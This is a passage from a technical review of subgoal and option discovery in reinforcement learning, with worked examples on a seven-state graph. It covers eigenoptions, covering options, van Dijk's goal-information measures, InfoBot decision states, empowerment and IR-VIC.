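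The results of the tests with rewards are less one-sided. Agents with eigenoptions did better than agents with doorway options when the goal was far from the doorways, but the doorway options were more competitive when the goal was near a doorway. The comparison used 64 eigenoptions and only four doorway options, so some of the advantage may come from the number of options.

### Covering options

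Eigenoptions began as a way to reuse vectors that researchers had developed for approximating value functions. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, start from an explicit objective. The cover time is the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state, and for a graph with $n$ states its expected value obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2}\,(1 + o(1)),$$

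where $\lambda_2$ is the second-lowest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian and the $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows. Raising $\lambda_2$ therefore lowers the bound.

The algorithm finds the states with the highest and lowest values in the second eigenvector, creates an option from each to the other, and adds a link between them to the graph. It then recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. In the seven-state example, the first link could join a1 to b1, which raises the second eigenvalue of $L$ from 0.27 to 0.79. The extremes of the new eigenvector are a2 and b2, so the algorithm links those states next. The doorway becomes less of a bottleneck with each round, and no option leads to it.

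Jinnai and colleagues prove that each round improves the bound if only one eigenvector has the eigenvalue $\lambda_2$. An open square grid fails this condition in the first round because its left–right and up–down eigenvectors both have that eigenvalue. The guarantee also applies only to the bound; the cover time itself can rise when a graph gains an edge. In practice, the method worked on both kinds of grid. With eight options, the expected cover time of a four-room grid fell from 1,094.8 to 672.0 steps.

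Eigenoptions came close, at 695.9, even though Jinnai and colleagues had restricted each one to start in only one state. This restriction matters. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) compared covering options with unrestricted eigenoptions in the four-room grid. Covering options were better when the agent had few options, and a single one was enough to reduce the median diffusion time. With more options, eigenoptions gave the lower diffusion time. In ten tasks with random starts and goals, four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, while covering options did not speed it up, probably because the agent is rarely in the one state where a covering option can start, and even then it may choose something else.

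### Learning the eigenvectors from experience

An agent can estimate these eigenvectors without ever writing down the state graph. The successor representation records how often the agent expects to visit each state $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\Psi_\pi(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s'\} \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right], \qquad \Psi_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

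The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{S_t = s'\}$ is 1 when the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy $\pi$. After each move, the agent can use its estimate for the state it has entered to adjust its estimate for the state it has just left.

$\Psi_\pi$ has the same eigenvectors as $P_\pi$. Under a uniformly random policy, multiplying each entry of such an eigenvector by the square root of that state's number of neighbours gives an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, up to a constant factor. The order is reversed, so the highest eigenvalues of $\Psi_\pi$ correspond to the lowest ones of the Laplacian. The result, as Machado and colleagues stated it in 2021, requires deterministic actions, reversible moves and the same number of actions in every state. The seven-state example breaks the last condition, since a3 has three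 actions and a1 has two, but the effect is slight. The eigenvector of $\Psi_\pi$ gives a3 a value of 0.76 instead of 0.73.

Outside those conditions, the successor representation differs from the Laplacian because it depends on transition probabilities and on the policy, both of which an unweighted state graph omits. An agent that already prefers certain destinations would get different eigenvectors from one that moves at random. The eigenoption experiments of 2021 use a uniformly random policy, so they don't test the effect of such preferences.

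In 2017 Machado and colleagues applied eigenoptions to large problems, Atari games, by recording how the console's 1,024 bits of memory changed over 25,000 transitions. One option in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, scored 28 points although the method never used the score. This result is striking but anecdotal, because they examined all 1,024 options and reported a selection. Klissarov and colleagues note that with neural networks it is more common to stop an option at random, because errors in the estimated action values make the original stopping rule unreliable. An option that stops at random still has a direction but no definite end state, so it is hard to say which subgoal it stands for.

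### Distances between states, and bottlenecks again

The eigenvectors can also serve as coordinates. Each state becomes a point whose coordinates are its values in the first few eigenvectors after the constant one, and several researchers had assumed that nearby points are states an agent can easily travel between. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, show mazes where this fails and a state far from the goal appears closer than one near it. Their correction divides each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue:

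$$\phi(s) = \left(\frac{e_2(s)}{\sqrt{\lambda_2}}, \frac{e_3(s)}{\sqrt{\lambda_3}}, \dots\right).$$

With this correction, if we use all the eigenvectors of $L$, the squared distance between two states is proportional to their commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. Without the correction, a full set of length-1 eigenvectors puts every pair of states at the same distance, $\sqrt{2}$. In the seven-state example, the corrected distances are 0.82 between a1 and a2 and 1.83 between a1 and b1, which correspond to commute times of 10.7 and 53.3 steps.

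Wang and colleagues used these distances to look for bottleneck states. They scored each state by the inverse of its summed distance to all the others and marked a fifth of the states as bottlenecks. They write that these were the states with the lowest scores, but by their definition central states score highest. In the seven-state example, D has the highest score at 0.140, a3 and b3 score 0.137, and the outer states score 0.122.

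On maps of four mazes, the corrected distances identified passages that many routes share, while the uncorrected ones missed some of them and marked places off to the side. The comparison was visual, and did not score the states against a list of known doorways or test them as subgoals for a learning agent. The method also labels a fixed one fifth of states as bottlenecks, which gives about 78 in a maze of 391 states, however many doorways the maze has. The score is higher for states that are close to all the others, so it would mark the middle of an empty room.

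The correction has no effect on eigenoptions. Dividing an eigenvector by a positive number scales all its intrinsic rewards equally, so the best policy and its end points stay the same.

### Letting rewards into the eigenvectors

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes eigenoptions from the default representation instead of the successor representation, so that they reflect rewards as well as transitions. With these eigenoptions, the agent's exploration responded to rewards, and it collected more reward while exploring than it did with the successor representation. An eigenvector of the default representation could therefore distinguish two regions that have identical connections but different penalties for moving, as betweenness does when edge lengths include those penalties.

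*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) computes the Laplacian representation from agent-centric features, the parts of an observation that belong to the agent's own dynamics. Two screens that differ only in the background could then count as the same state. The intrinsic rewards from this representation remain independent of the task's reward.

Neither change takes the goal distribution into account. The default representation can reflect penalties for crossing some states, but its features are meant to carry over when the rewards at terminal states change, and a goal's reward is usually at a terminal state. If b1 became the only goal in the seven-state example, the ordinary eigenoptions would still end at the same outer states, but the subgoal chosen by weighted betweenness would move from D to b3.

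## Subgoals as states where an agent needs new information about its goal

The information account starts with the goal distribution, which the eigenvector methods do not use. It measures how much an agent must know about its current goal at each step and places subgoals where that knowledge must change.

The account rests on a premise from biology that van Dijk and colleagues call the information parsimony hypothesis. Processing information takes energy. The retina of a resting blowfly uses about a tenth of the fly's energy, and the human brain uses about a fifth of a person's. Evolution should therefore favour organisms that process no more information than they need. For example, fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes.

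van Dijk answers one obvious objection in his thesis. Two early advocates of a similar idea, Barlow and Attneave, predicted that brains would strip the redundancy out of sensory messages. Barlow later gave up the prediction, partly because the higher levels of the brain have far more neurons, which suggests that redundancy increases there. van Dijk replies that his hypothesis is about discarding irrelevant information. If a brain stores whatever it keeps many times over, keeping irrelevant information costs even more. That is a fair reply, but the energy figures are for whole eyes and whole brains, and they don't show that keeping a goal in mind is an expensive part of the work.

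In the model, the agent knows its goal completely and stores it in a long-term memory without penalty. A small working memory holds the part of the goal the agent is using to choose its next action, and only this working memory is limited.

### The least an agent must know

Let $U(s,a,g)$ be the reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. The problem is to find the policy that uses the least information about the goal while still performing at some required level $C$:

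$$\min_{\pi(a \mid s,g)} I(G;A \mid S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[U(S,A,G)] \ge C.$$

The minimum is the relevant goal information for that level of performance. To solve the problem, write the information out in full:

$$I(G;A \mid S) = \sum_{s,g,a} p(s,g)\,\pi(a \mid s,g) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)}{p(a \mid s)}, \qquad p(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,g).$$

The distribution $p(a \mid s)$ is the agent's habit in state $s$, meaning how often it takes each action there, averaged over its goals. The information is low when the agent's behaviour for each goal stays close to this habit.

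A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ turns the constraint into a price on performance, so the quantity to minimise becomes $\Lambda = I(G;A \mid S) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. We now differentiate with respect to a single probability $\pi(a \mid s,g)$. The derivative of $\pi \log \pi$ contributes an extra 1, but the habit also shifts when $\pi$ does, and that shift cancels the 1. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial \pi(a \mid s,g)} = p(s,g)\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)}{p(a \mid s)} - \beta\,U(s,a,g)\right].$$

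The probabilities of the actions have to add up to 1, so at the minimum the bracket must have the same value for every action. With natural logarithms, the solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{1}{Z(s,g)}\; p(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta U(s,a,g)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The thesis prints $-\beta U$ in the exponent. That must be a slip, since it contradicts the thesis's own derivative and would make the agent prefer its worst actions. A parallel formula in the preceding chapter has the plus sign.

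The habit and the policy depend on each other, and the expected reward $U$ also depends on the policy. An iterative procedure therefore finds the solution by alternating between updating the policy and habit and updating the values by value iteration.

When $\beta = 0$, the agent ignores its goal and acts from habit alone. As $\beta$ grows, it favours better actions more strongly, and in the limit it takes only the best ones. If several actions are equally good, it chooses among them in proportion to their probabilities under its habit.

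Suppose an agent is in a cell with eight equally likely goals. Three require a move north, one requires a move east, and the other four can be reached equally fast either way. The agent uses the least goal information if it goes north three times out of four for those last four goals, which matches the ratio among the goals that leave no choice. This takes 0.41 bits. Choosing between north and east by a fair coin would take 0.45 bits, and always going north would take 0.54, because every move east would then reveal exactly which goal the agent has. If no goal required a move east, the agent could always go north and would need no goal information.

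### What the agent does in a world of rooms

van Dijk solved the problem for a grid of rooms like the ones Şimşek and Barto had used, with every cell equally likely to be the goal. An agent that always takes a shortest path needs 1.06 bits of goal information per step on average. Naming the goal takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to roughly 675 cells.

The contrast is a little smaller than it looks. An agent with four actions can never use more than $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to choose an action, however many goals there are, so most of the gap comes from the small number of actions. The figure is also an average per step. Over a long trip the agent needs different bits at different times, which it can get only because its long-term memory holds the whole goal.

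An agent that can accept somewhat worse performance needs even less information. In a six-room world where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.9, van Dijk and colleagues found that half of the information needed for the best policy was enough to achieve close to 90 per cent of that policy's performance.

Saving information also changes the agent's routes. An agent that chooses at random among the shortest paths spreads out over the rooms. Van Dijk's information-saving agent also takes shortest paths, but it tends to follow straight lines through the doorways, so a map of where it spends its time looks like a lattice. He calls this ritualised behaviour. It results from the proportional rule for ties. When several moves are equally good, the agent favours the one that more of its other goals require, so trips to different goals share stretches of path.

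The amount of goal information also varies from cell to cell. It is low near the outer walls, because an agent there is usually heading for a goal in the same outer region and seldom has to turn back. It is higher in the middle of the world, where the goal could be in any direction. An agent often needs less goal information in a doorway than in the cells next to it, since only two moves are useful there. The 2010 paper reports local peaks in front of doorways and at "crossing points", cells inside a room where the routes to different doorways split.

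van Dijk and colleagues interpret these peaks in two ways. One is that the agent puts off commitments. As long as the same move suits many goals, it makes that move, and it reaches a crossing point when it can no longer avoid choosing a room. The other interpretation takes the side of someone watching the agent. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(G;A \mid S)$ is also the amount that an action reveals about the goal to an observer who knows the agent's state. An agent that uses little goal information therefore hides its goal well, and it gives the most away at crossing points. Neither effect was built in. Both follow from minimising the same quantity.

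An agent might also want to use less information about its own position, and van Dijk penalized this as well. For an agent that behaves optimally, the relative weight of the two penalties made no difference. An agent that doesn't behave optimally had some room to trade one kind of information for the other. If it knew its position more precisely, it could consider its goal in less detail.

Position information can pick out quite different states. *A space of goals* (2021) studies simple open grids in which an agent is penalized for the information in its decisions as well as for its steps. Routes with a low total penalty often pass through corners, because a single habit has to work for as many cells as possible. In a grid that allows diagonal moves, a corner isn't on any shortest path between two other cells, so its betweenness is zero.

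### New and discarded goal information

An agent may need as much information about its goal in one cell as in the previous one without needing any new information. If it has been heading for the east door for ten steps, it already has the information it needs for the eleventh. To find where the agent needs new information, van Dijk and colleagues subtract the information that its past already reflects.

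In the thesis, the past is the list of all earlier states and actions, $E_{t-1} = (S_0, A_0, \dots, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1})$. The new goal information at state $s$ is

$$I_{\text{new}}(s) = I(G; A_t \mid E_{t-1}, S_t = s).$$

Imagine again an observer who has watched the whole trip so far and worked out how likely each goal is. New goal information is how much this observer learns about the goal, on average, from the next move. Van Dijk estimated it similarly, by sampling trips, updating the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule after each action, and measuring how much the uncertainty fell.

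The thesis adds a second quantity, the discarded goal information:

$$I_{\text{old}}(s) = I(G; E_{t-1} \mid A_t, S_t = s).$$

This is the information about the goal that the past provides and the current action doesn't. For example, if an agent in an open grid came from the west and now turns north, its goal can't be to the north-west, because it would have wasted steps by going east, but the turn north alone doesn't rule out such a goal.

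van Dijk weighted both quantities by how often the agent visits each state and mapped them in a world of six rooms. Both are high around the doorways, which he explains by the agent's switch from knowing which door to take to knowing where in the next room the goal is.

The new information has local peaks at crossings between doorways, but the discarded information does not. An agent passing through a room has to choose among the exits. It can still use what it already knew, that its goal is outside the room, and it now adds which way to leave. Van Dijk therefore distinguishes doorway subgoals, where the agent exchanges one piece of goal information for another, from crossing subgoals, where it only adds to what it has.

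The second type is the most original result of this work. A crossing in the middle of a room doesn't separate anything, so a method that looks for cuts wouldn't mark it. The evidence is a pair of maps, though, on which van Dijk marks the crossings by their position between doorways. He doesn't give a rule for how high a local peak must be to count as a subgoal.

The word "discarded" is also too strong, because the formula compares the past only with the current action. An agent might not need a fact for its current action but still need it five actions later, so discarding it would be a mistake. $I_{\text{old}}$ is therefore an upper limit on what the agent can safely forget. $I_{\text{new}}$ is a lower limit on what it has to fetch, because the formula assumes that the agent has kept everything its past actions reflected.

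The choice of weights also affects which states stand out. The 2010 paper had already mapped new goal information, using the preceding actions in sequences of up to five steps. The agent needed almost the same total information at two cells, but much more of it was new at the one in front of a doorway. The largest transitions in that map were "at doorways and at corners", while the thesis, which weights each state by how often the agent is there, emphasises doorways and crossings.

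### The seven-state example

These quantities are easy to compute on the seven-state graph. Suppose the start and goal are different states, with all 42 ordered pairs equally likely. The agent follows the only shortest path and stops when it reaches the goal. Because the state and goal together determine the best action, the one-step goal information at a state equals the entropy of the agent's next move from there.

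Across the 42 trips, the agent makes 22 moves from a3. Twelve go to D, five to a1 and five to a2, which gives an entropy of 1.45 bits. From D, the doorway, it makes 12 moves in each direction, so the entropy there is exactly 1 bit. It makes six moves from a1, all on trips that start there. One goes to a2 and five go to a3, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The average over all moves is 1.12 bits, while naming one of six possible goals takes 2.58 bits.

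The new information depends on how the agent got there:

- At a3, eight of the 22 moves are on trips that came from a1 or a2. The goal must lie on the other side, so the agent continues to D and needs nothing new. Eight more are on trips that came through D. The goal is now a1 or a2 with equal probability, and the agent needs 1 bit. The remaining six are on trips that start at a3 and need 1.25 bits each.
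- At D, an agent that arrives from one side always leaves by the other. Only the six trips that start at D need any new information, 1 bit each.
- At a1, the six trips need 0.65 bits each, all of it new.

| State | One-step goal information (bits) | Moves from the state per trip | New information per move | New information per trip | Discarded information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3, b3 | 1.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0 |
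| D | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0 |

The new information adds up to 1.25 bits per trip over the seven states. An agent that forgot everything after each step would need 2.46 bits, about twice as much.

So new information peaks beside the doorway D, at a3 and b3, even though betweenness ranks D first in this graph. All the new information at D comes from trips that begin there, because an agent passing through has already decided to cross and doesn't yet have to decide what to do on the other side.

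The scores depend on two choices in this calculation. The first is not to count stopping as an action. If stopping counted, the agent would also need information at each state to know whether it had arrived, and the scores per trip would be 0.80 for a3, 0.61 for D and 0.09 for a1. The order would stay the same, but D would be much closer to the top. The second is to weight states by how often the agent moves from them. Without that weight, the outer states would come just behind a3, and the doorway would come last.

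The last column of the table shows that the discarded information is zero at every state of this graph. This is surprising because, according to van Dijk's explanation, an agent that has crossed to the right triangle should be able to drop the knowledge that its goal is on the right. But when the agent moves from b3 to b1, the goal can only be b1, which implies that it is on the right. The agent has made its old knowledge more precise without discarding any of it, and the same is true at every other state.

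Van Dijk's signature therefore classifies a3 and b3 as crossings, although they are next to the only doorway. His grids do show discarded information around doorways, but a doorway alone isn't enough to produce it. It must come from something the seven-state graph lacks, such as alternative routes or moves that suit goals in several directions.

### Sorting goals into groups

Instead of looking for single states, we can also ask which goals an agent can afford to confuse. van Dijk put a narrow channel between the goal and the agent's actions, so that the agent receives only a label $\tilde G_1$ with a few possible values. He then used the information bottleneck to find the labels that say most about the agent's actions:

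$$\min_{p(\tilde g_1 \mid g)} I(G;\tilde G_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\tilde G_1; A \mid S) \ge C_1.$$

The solution has the same form as before, with a habit multiplied by an exponential:

$$p(\tilde g_1 \mid g) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(\tilde g_1) \exp\left[-\beta \sum_s p(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(a \mid s,g)\,\big\|\,p(a \mid s,\tilde g_1)\bigr)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the typical behaviour for a label predicts the behaviour for goal $g$, and it is zero when they are identical. Goals that call for the same actions from most places get the same label. (The thesis leaves out the factor $-\beta$ here, and without it goals would favour the labels that fit them worst.)

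With the constraint set as high as possible, each goal got exactly one label. Goals with the same label formed connected patches, with borders that tended to fall at doorways. In the six-room world with six labels, the patches matched the rooms especially well. This makes sense because an agent outside a room needs nearly the same moves to reach any goal inside it.

To decide how many labels are best, van Dijk divided the information the labels carry about the goal by the most they could carry, $I(G;\tilde G_1)/\log_2 |\tilde G_1|$. This ratio peaked at four labels in a world of four rooms, six in a world of six and nine in a world of nine. In an asymmetric world of six rooms, it peaked at seven, with the large north-eastern room split in two.

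The exception shows that the ratio measures how evenly the labels divide the goals. When each goal has exactly one label and all goals are equally likely, $I(G;\tilde G_1)$ is the entropy of the labels, and the ratio is 1 whenever all the groups are the same size, so six equal patches of an empty hall would also give a ratio of 1. The ratio peaks at the number of rooms when the rooms are about equally large, but when one is much larger, the ratio is higher if that room is split. The peaks are also slight, since van Dijk plots them on a scale from 0.97 to 1. The borders of the patches follow the walls, which is better evidence that goal information reflects rooms.

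van Dijk then tried a different constraint and got groups that ignore the walls. Knowing the goal helps an agent in a second way, by making its own position useful. Someone on a staircase can't use the fact that they are on the fourth floor until they know whether their destination is higher or lower. A label $\tilde G_2$ that preserves this kind of help keeps $I(S;A \mid \tilde G_2)$ high. In the nine-room world, the resulting groups spilled over into neighbouring rooms and were arranged around the centre, much like compass bearings. When there were enough labels, some small groups marked the centre itself.

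He points out that this depends on the available actions. $I(\tilde G_1;A \mid S)$ compares actions within one state at a time, so renaming the actions differently in every cell would not change it. But $I(S;A \mid \tilde G_2)$ compares actions across states, which only makes sense if "north" in one cell is the same action as "north" in another. A state graph contains the moves but not their names, so no method that uses the graph alone could find the compass-like groups. The first set of groups can be computed from the graph, the goal distribution and a rule for choosing among shortest paths.

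### From transition states to options

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* uses these measurements to create a hierarchical policy of options automatically. It treats the transition states, where the agent has to consider new goal information, as the subgoals for a class of tasks and builds the policy from them.

Between one transition state and the next, an agent needs little or no new information about its goal, so it can follow a fixed option. In the seven-state example, an agent at b1 whose goal is in the left triangle could start an option that leads to a3. It wouldn't need to consult its goal again until it got there, and then it would need one bit to choose between a1 and a2. An agent whose goal is D or b3 would have to be able to interrupt the option, though, or it would go past its goal.

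Options that save goal information may not help an agent learn. The 2010 paper and the thesis chapter measure information and map where it peaks, but neither compares agents that use these subgoals with agents that use betweenness or random subgoals. That comparison would show how much the choice of state affects learning. Van Dijk and colleagues complained that researchers had hardly compared the existing methods with each other.

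Their main argument is that designers of other methods first assume what good structure looks like, such as a bottleneck or a cluster, and then build an algorithm to find it. They instead define a subgoal as a point where the task changes for the agent because a new part of the goal begins to guide its actions. This identifies doorways without anyone having to define them in advance, which is a real advantage. The same quantity also accounts for the agent's preferred paths and the crossings, and it applies just as well to tasks in which the goal isn't a place.

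But this account also needs assumptions. Someone has to choose the distributions of goals and starting states, and D's score in the seven-state example shows how much the starting states can matter. Someone also has to decide which information to penalize, and van Dijk's two sets of goal groups show that this choice can determine whether walls matter at all.

*Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (2024) defines subgoals as key states that only a handful of actions can lead through, and argues that they should depend on the geometry of the transition graph and not on the task. These subgoals can still change with the agent's current state, because some moves can't be reversed. An agent that knows nothing about its future tasks has good reason to prefer this kind of definition. But if the agent knows that nearly all its goals will be in one room, the definition ignores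 useful information.

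## Information measures in learning agents: decision states, empowerment and free energy

Van Dijk calculated goal information by going through every state, action and goal of a small grid. A learning agent usually can't do this, because it sees only part of its surroundings and has no list of the possible goals. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network with a penalty that is an upper bound on goal information. They then used the trained network to guide exploration in mazes new to the agent.

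### InfoBot's price on goal information

InfoBot's agent learns a policy that maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, I(A;G \mid S),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of goal information. (Van Dijk's $\beta$ priced performance, so a high value there has the same effect as a low value here.)

Goyal and colleagues rewrite the information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and a default policy, $\pi_0(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g)\,\pi(a \mid s,g)$. The default is what the agent would do on average without knowing its goal. It differs from van Dijk's habit only in that it weights each goal by its overall probability instead of its probability given state $s$. This makes the divergence slightly higher than the true information. At a3 in the seven-state example, it is 1.49 bits instead of 1.45.

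Averaging over goals is impractical if there are very many of them or if the agent doesn't know how likely each one is. The network therefore has two parts. An encoder turns the state and the goal into a random vector $Z$, and a decoder chooses the action from the state and $Z$ alone. Everything the action reflects about the goal has to pass through $Z$, so $I(A;G \mid S)$ can't exceed $I(Z;G \mid S)$. The second step replaces the average encoding in each state, $p(Z \mid S)$, with a fixed bell curve $q(Z)$, which can only raise the penalty:

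$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\mathrm{enc}}(Z \mid S,G)\,\big\|\,q(Z)\bigr) = I(Z;G \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Z \mid S)\,\big\|\,q(Z)\bigr) \;\ge\; I(A;G \mid S).$$

The agent maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times the left-hand side, which is a lower bound on $J$. (One line of the published derivation has the inequality backwards, but the appendix has it right.)

After training, the agent follows its default behaviour nearly everywhere and departs from it where the goal makes enough difference to the reward. Goyal and colleagues call these places decision states. In practice, a state's score is the divergence on the left-hand side, which includes the last term of the equation as well as the goal information. Training pushes that term down in the mazes the agent has practised in. In an unfamiliar maze, the term could be high because the state looks unusual,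 even if the goal makes no difference there.

In the seven-state example, the clearest decision states for an agent without memory would be a3 and b3, where one-step goal information is highest. The maze agents remembered past observations, so their penalty is closer to new goal information, which is also much lower at D than at a3.

### What InfoBot's experiments found

The first experiments test whether the penalty alone helps an agent in larger mazes than the ones it trained on. They use MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent sees only a few cells around it and earns a reward only at the goal. In one task the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. After training in small rooms, InfoBot succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts in medium rooms and 61 per cent in large ones, compared with 56 and 36 per cent for a standard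 goal-conditioned agent. InfoBot's own network, trained without the penalty, succeeded in 44 and 24 per cent, so the architecture doesn't explain the gain.

In another task, the rooms form a chain with the goal in the last room. Agents trained on two rooms were tested on ten. When the rooms were small, InfoBot solved nearly all of the mazes, while the standard agent solved fewer than half. A third task used mazes with dead ends. Agents trained on a 6 × 6 maze had to reach a goal in an 11 × 11 one. InfoBot reached it in 64 per cent of attempts, compared with 47 per cent for an agent rewarded for curiosity and 37 per cent for a hierarchical agent.

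The penalty evidently produces habits that carry over to new mazes. In the chains of rooms the agent learned to follow walls, and in the nine-room task it went straight from doorway to doorway. But these agents don't aim for decision states, so the scores don't show whether decision states make good subgoals.

The second set of experiments comes closer to that question. Goyal and colleagues froze the trained encoder, threw away the decoder and trained a new policy with the reward

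$$r_t = r_e(t) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{c(s_t)}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\mathrm{enc}}(Z \mid s_t,g_t)\,\big\|\,q(Z)\bigr).$$

Here $r_e$ is the reward from the environment and $c(s_t)$ is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The information term has changed sign because the first agent was penalized for using goal information, while the new one receives a bonus for visiting states where the first agent needed it. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits, so the agent doesn't stay at one junction forever.

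With three small rooms in a chain, agents given this bonus succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, slightly less often than agents given a bonus based on visit counts alone or on curiosity (95 per cent each). With five rooms, the success rate was 85 per cent with this bonus, 54 per cent with curiosity and zero with visit counts. None of the competing bonuses rewards an agent for reaching bottleneck states, so the experiments can't support the claim by Goyal and colleagues that decision states are better subgoals than bottleneck states. They take the results as support for this claim, which they also defend with an argument about corridors.

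What counts as the goal is also a problem in the MiniGrid tasks, because the agent receives its goal as its position relative to the target. That input changes with every step, so it also helps an agent with a narrow view work out where it is. A high score might therefore mark a place where the agent needs to know its position, a need that van Dijk had deliberately measured separately.

### Empowerment and the number of reachable states

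Empowerment drops the goal altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an agent, whatever the agent may later want to do. It is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to what it senses afterwards. If the agent senses the whole state, its $n$-step empowerment in state $s$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

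The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence in advance, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, show that the calculation is much simpler when actions have deterministic outcomes. The action sequence then determines the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that state. This entropy is highest when the agent makes all reachable states equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

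To apply this to the seven-state example, we give the agent an extra action that leaves it where it is. It can then end a sequence of $n$ actions in any state that is at most $n$ steps away.

| State | 1 step (bits) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total distance to the other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3, b3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 11 |
| D | 1.58 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 10 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 15 |

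Whether empowerment ranks the doorway D first depends on the horizon. With one step, a3 scores highest because it has the most neighbours, and D ties with the outer states for last place. With two steps, D can reach all seven states and comes first. With three steps, it ties with a3 and b3, and with four steps, every state has the same score.

The last column gives closeness centrality, a standard graph measure that ranks a state higher the shorter its total distance to all the others. It puts D first, and only two-step empowerment gives the same ranking. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On preferred states of agents*, found a strong correlation between empowerment and closeness in two larger settings, a grid where the agent can push a box and a set of random networks in which a few states have very many links. The correlation is useful to an agent because it can calculate empowerment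 from its immediate surroundings, while closeness depends on the whole graph.

The correlation has exceptions. In the box-pushing grid, it did not hold when the box was too far away to reach within the agent's horizon. In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had even a partial account of when empowerment correlates with such global properties.

For a deterministic world with a stay action, there is a simple reason to expect some relation. A state at distance 3 is out of reach at horizons 0, 1 and 2, so if we count the unreachable states at each horizon, we count it three times. The total distance from $s$ to the other states of an $N$-state graph is therefore

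$$\sum_{t} d(s,t) = \sum_{n \ge 0} \left(N - 2^{\mathfrak{E}_n(s)}\right).$$

For D, this gives (7 − 1) + (7 − 3) = 10. Closeness can therefore be calculated exactly from empowerment at every horizon, while empowerment at a single horizon supplies one term of the sum. Single-horizon empowerment correlates well with closeness if that term predicts the others well, as it may in a world that looks much the same everywhere. The correlation can be weak if something unusual, like the box, lies just beyond the horizon. The harder part of the question, which this doesn't answer, is which worlds are regular enough.

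Neither measure directly detects doorways. For example, suppose an agent has four moves and a stay action on a grid with two rooms larger than its horizon. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells from the middle of a room, but only $2n^2 + 1$ from a doorway in a thin wall, because the wall blocks its first step sideways. The doorway can match the middle of the room only when the horizon is long enough for the room's walls to restrict an agent that starts in the middle. Empowerment favours places from which the agent can easily reach many states, whereas a good subgoal may be a cramped spot that the agent has to go through.

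Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In a grid with a box that the agent can push but not see, Salge and colleagues report the same empowerment everywhere. If the agent can see the box, empowerment rises near it, because the agent can tell apart the outcomes of pushing it. If the box won't move, empowerment falls near it, whether or not the agent can see it. A graph of physical moves can't explain the rise near the pushable box, because the moves are the same whether or not the agent sees it. A graph of what the agent senses could, since seeing the box splits one apparent state into several.

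### IR-VIC: which option has the agent chosen?

Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, combined empowerment with InfoBot's penalty to find subgoals without external goals. They started from variational intrinsic control, a method of 2016 in which the agent picks an option $\Omega$ at random and learns to make the final state $S_f$ show which option it picked. This maximises a lower bound on $I(\Omega;S_f \mid S_0)$, so the agent learns options that reliably end in different places. IR-VIC subtracts a price for the information about the option that the agent uses along the way:

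$$\text{(lower bound on } I(\Omega;S_f \mid S_0)\text{)} \;-\; \beta \sum_t I(\Omega;A_t \mid S_t,S_0).$$

The subgoals are the states where the agent needs to know its option despite the penalty for using that information. The option takes the place of the goal in InfoBot.

The two terms pull against each other, because the option can affect the final state only through the agent's actions. Modhe and colleagues prove that

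$$I(\Omega;S_f \mid S_0) \le \sum_t I(\Omega;A_t \mid S_t,S_0).$$

The proof works backwards from the final state, which can't contain more information about the option than the previous state and action do together. By the chain rule, the information in that pair equals the information in the previous state plus the information that the action adds. Repeating this argument back to the start gives one term for each action.

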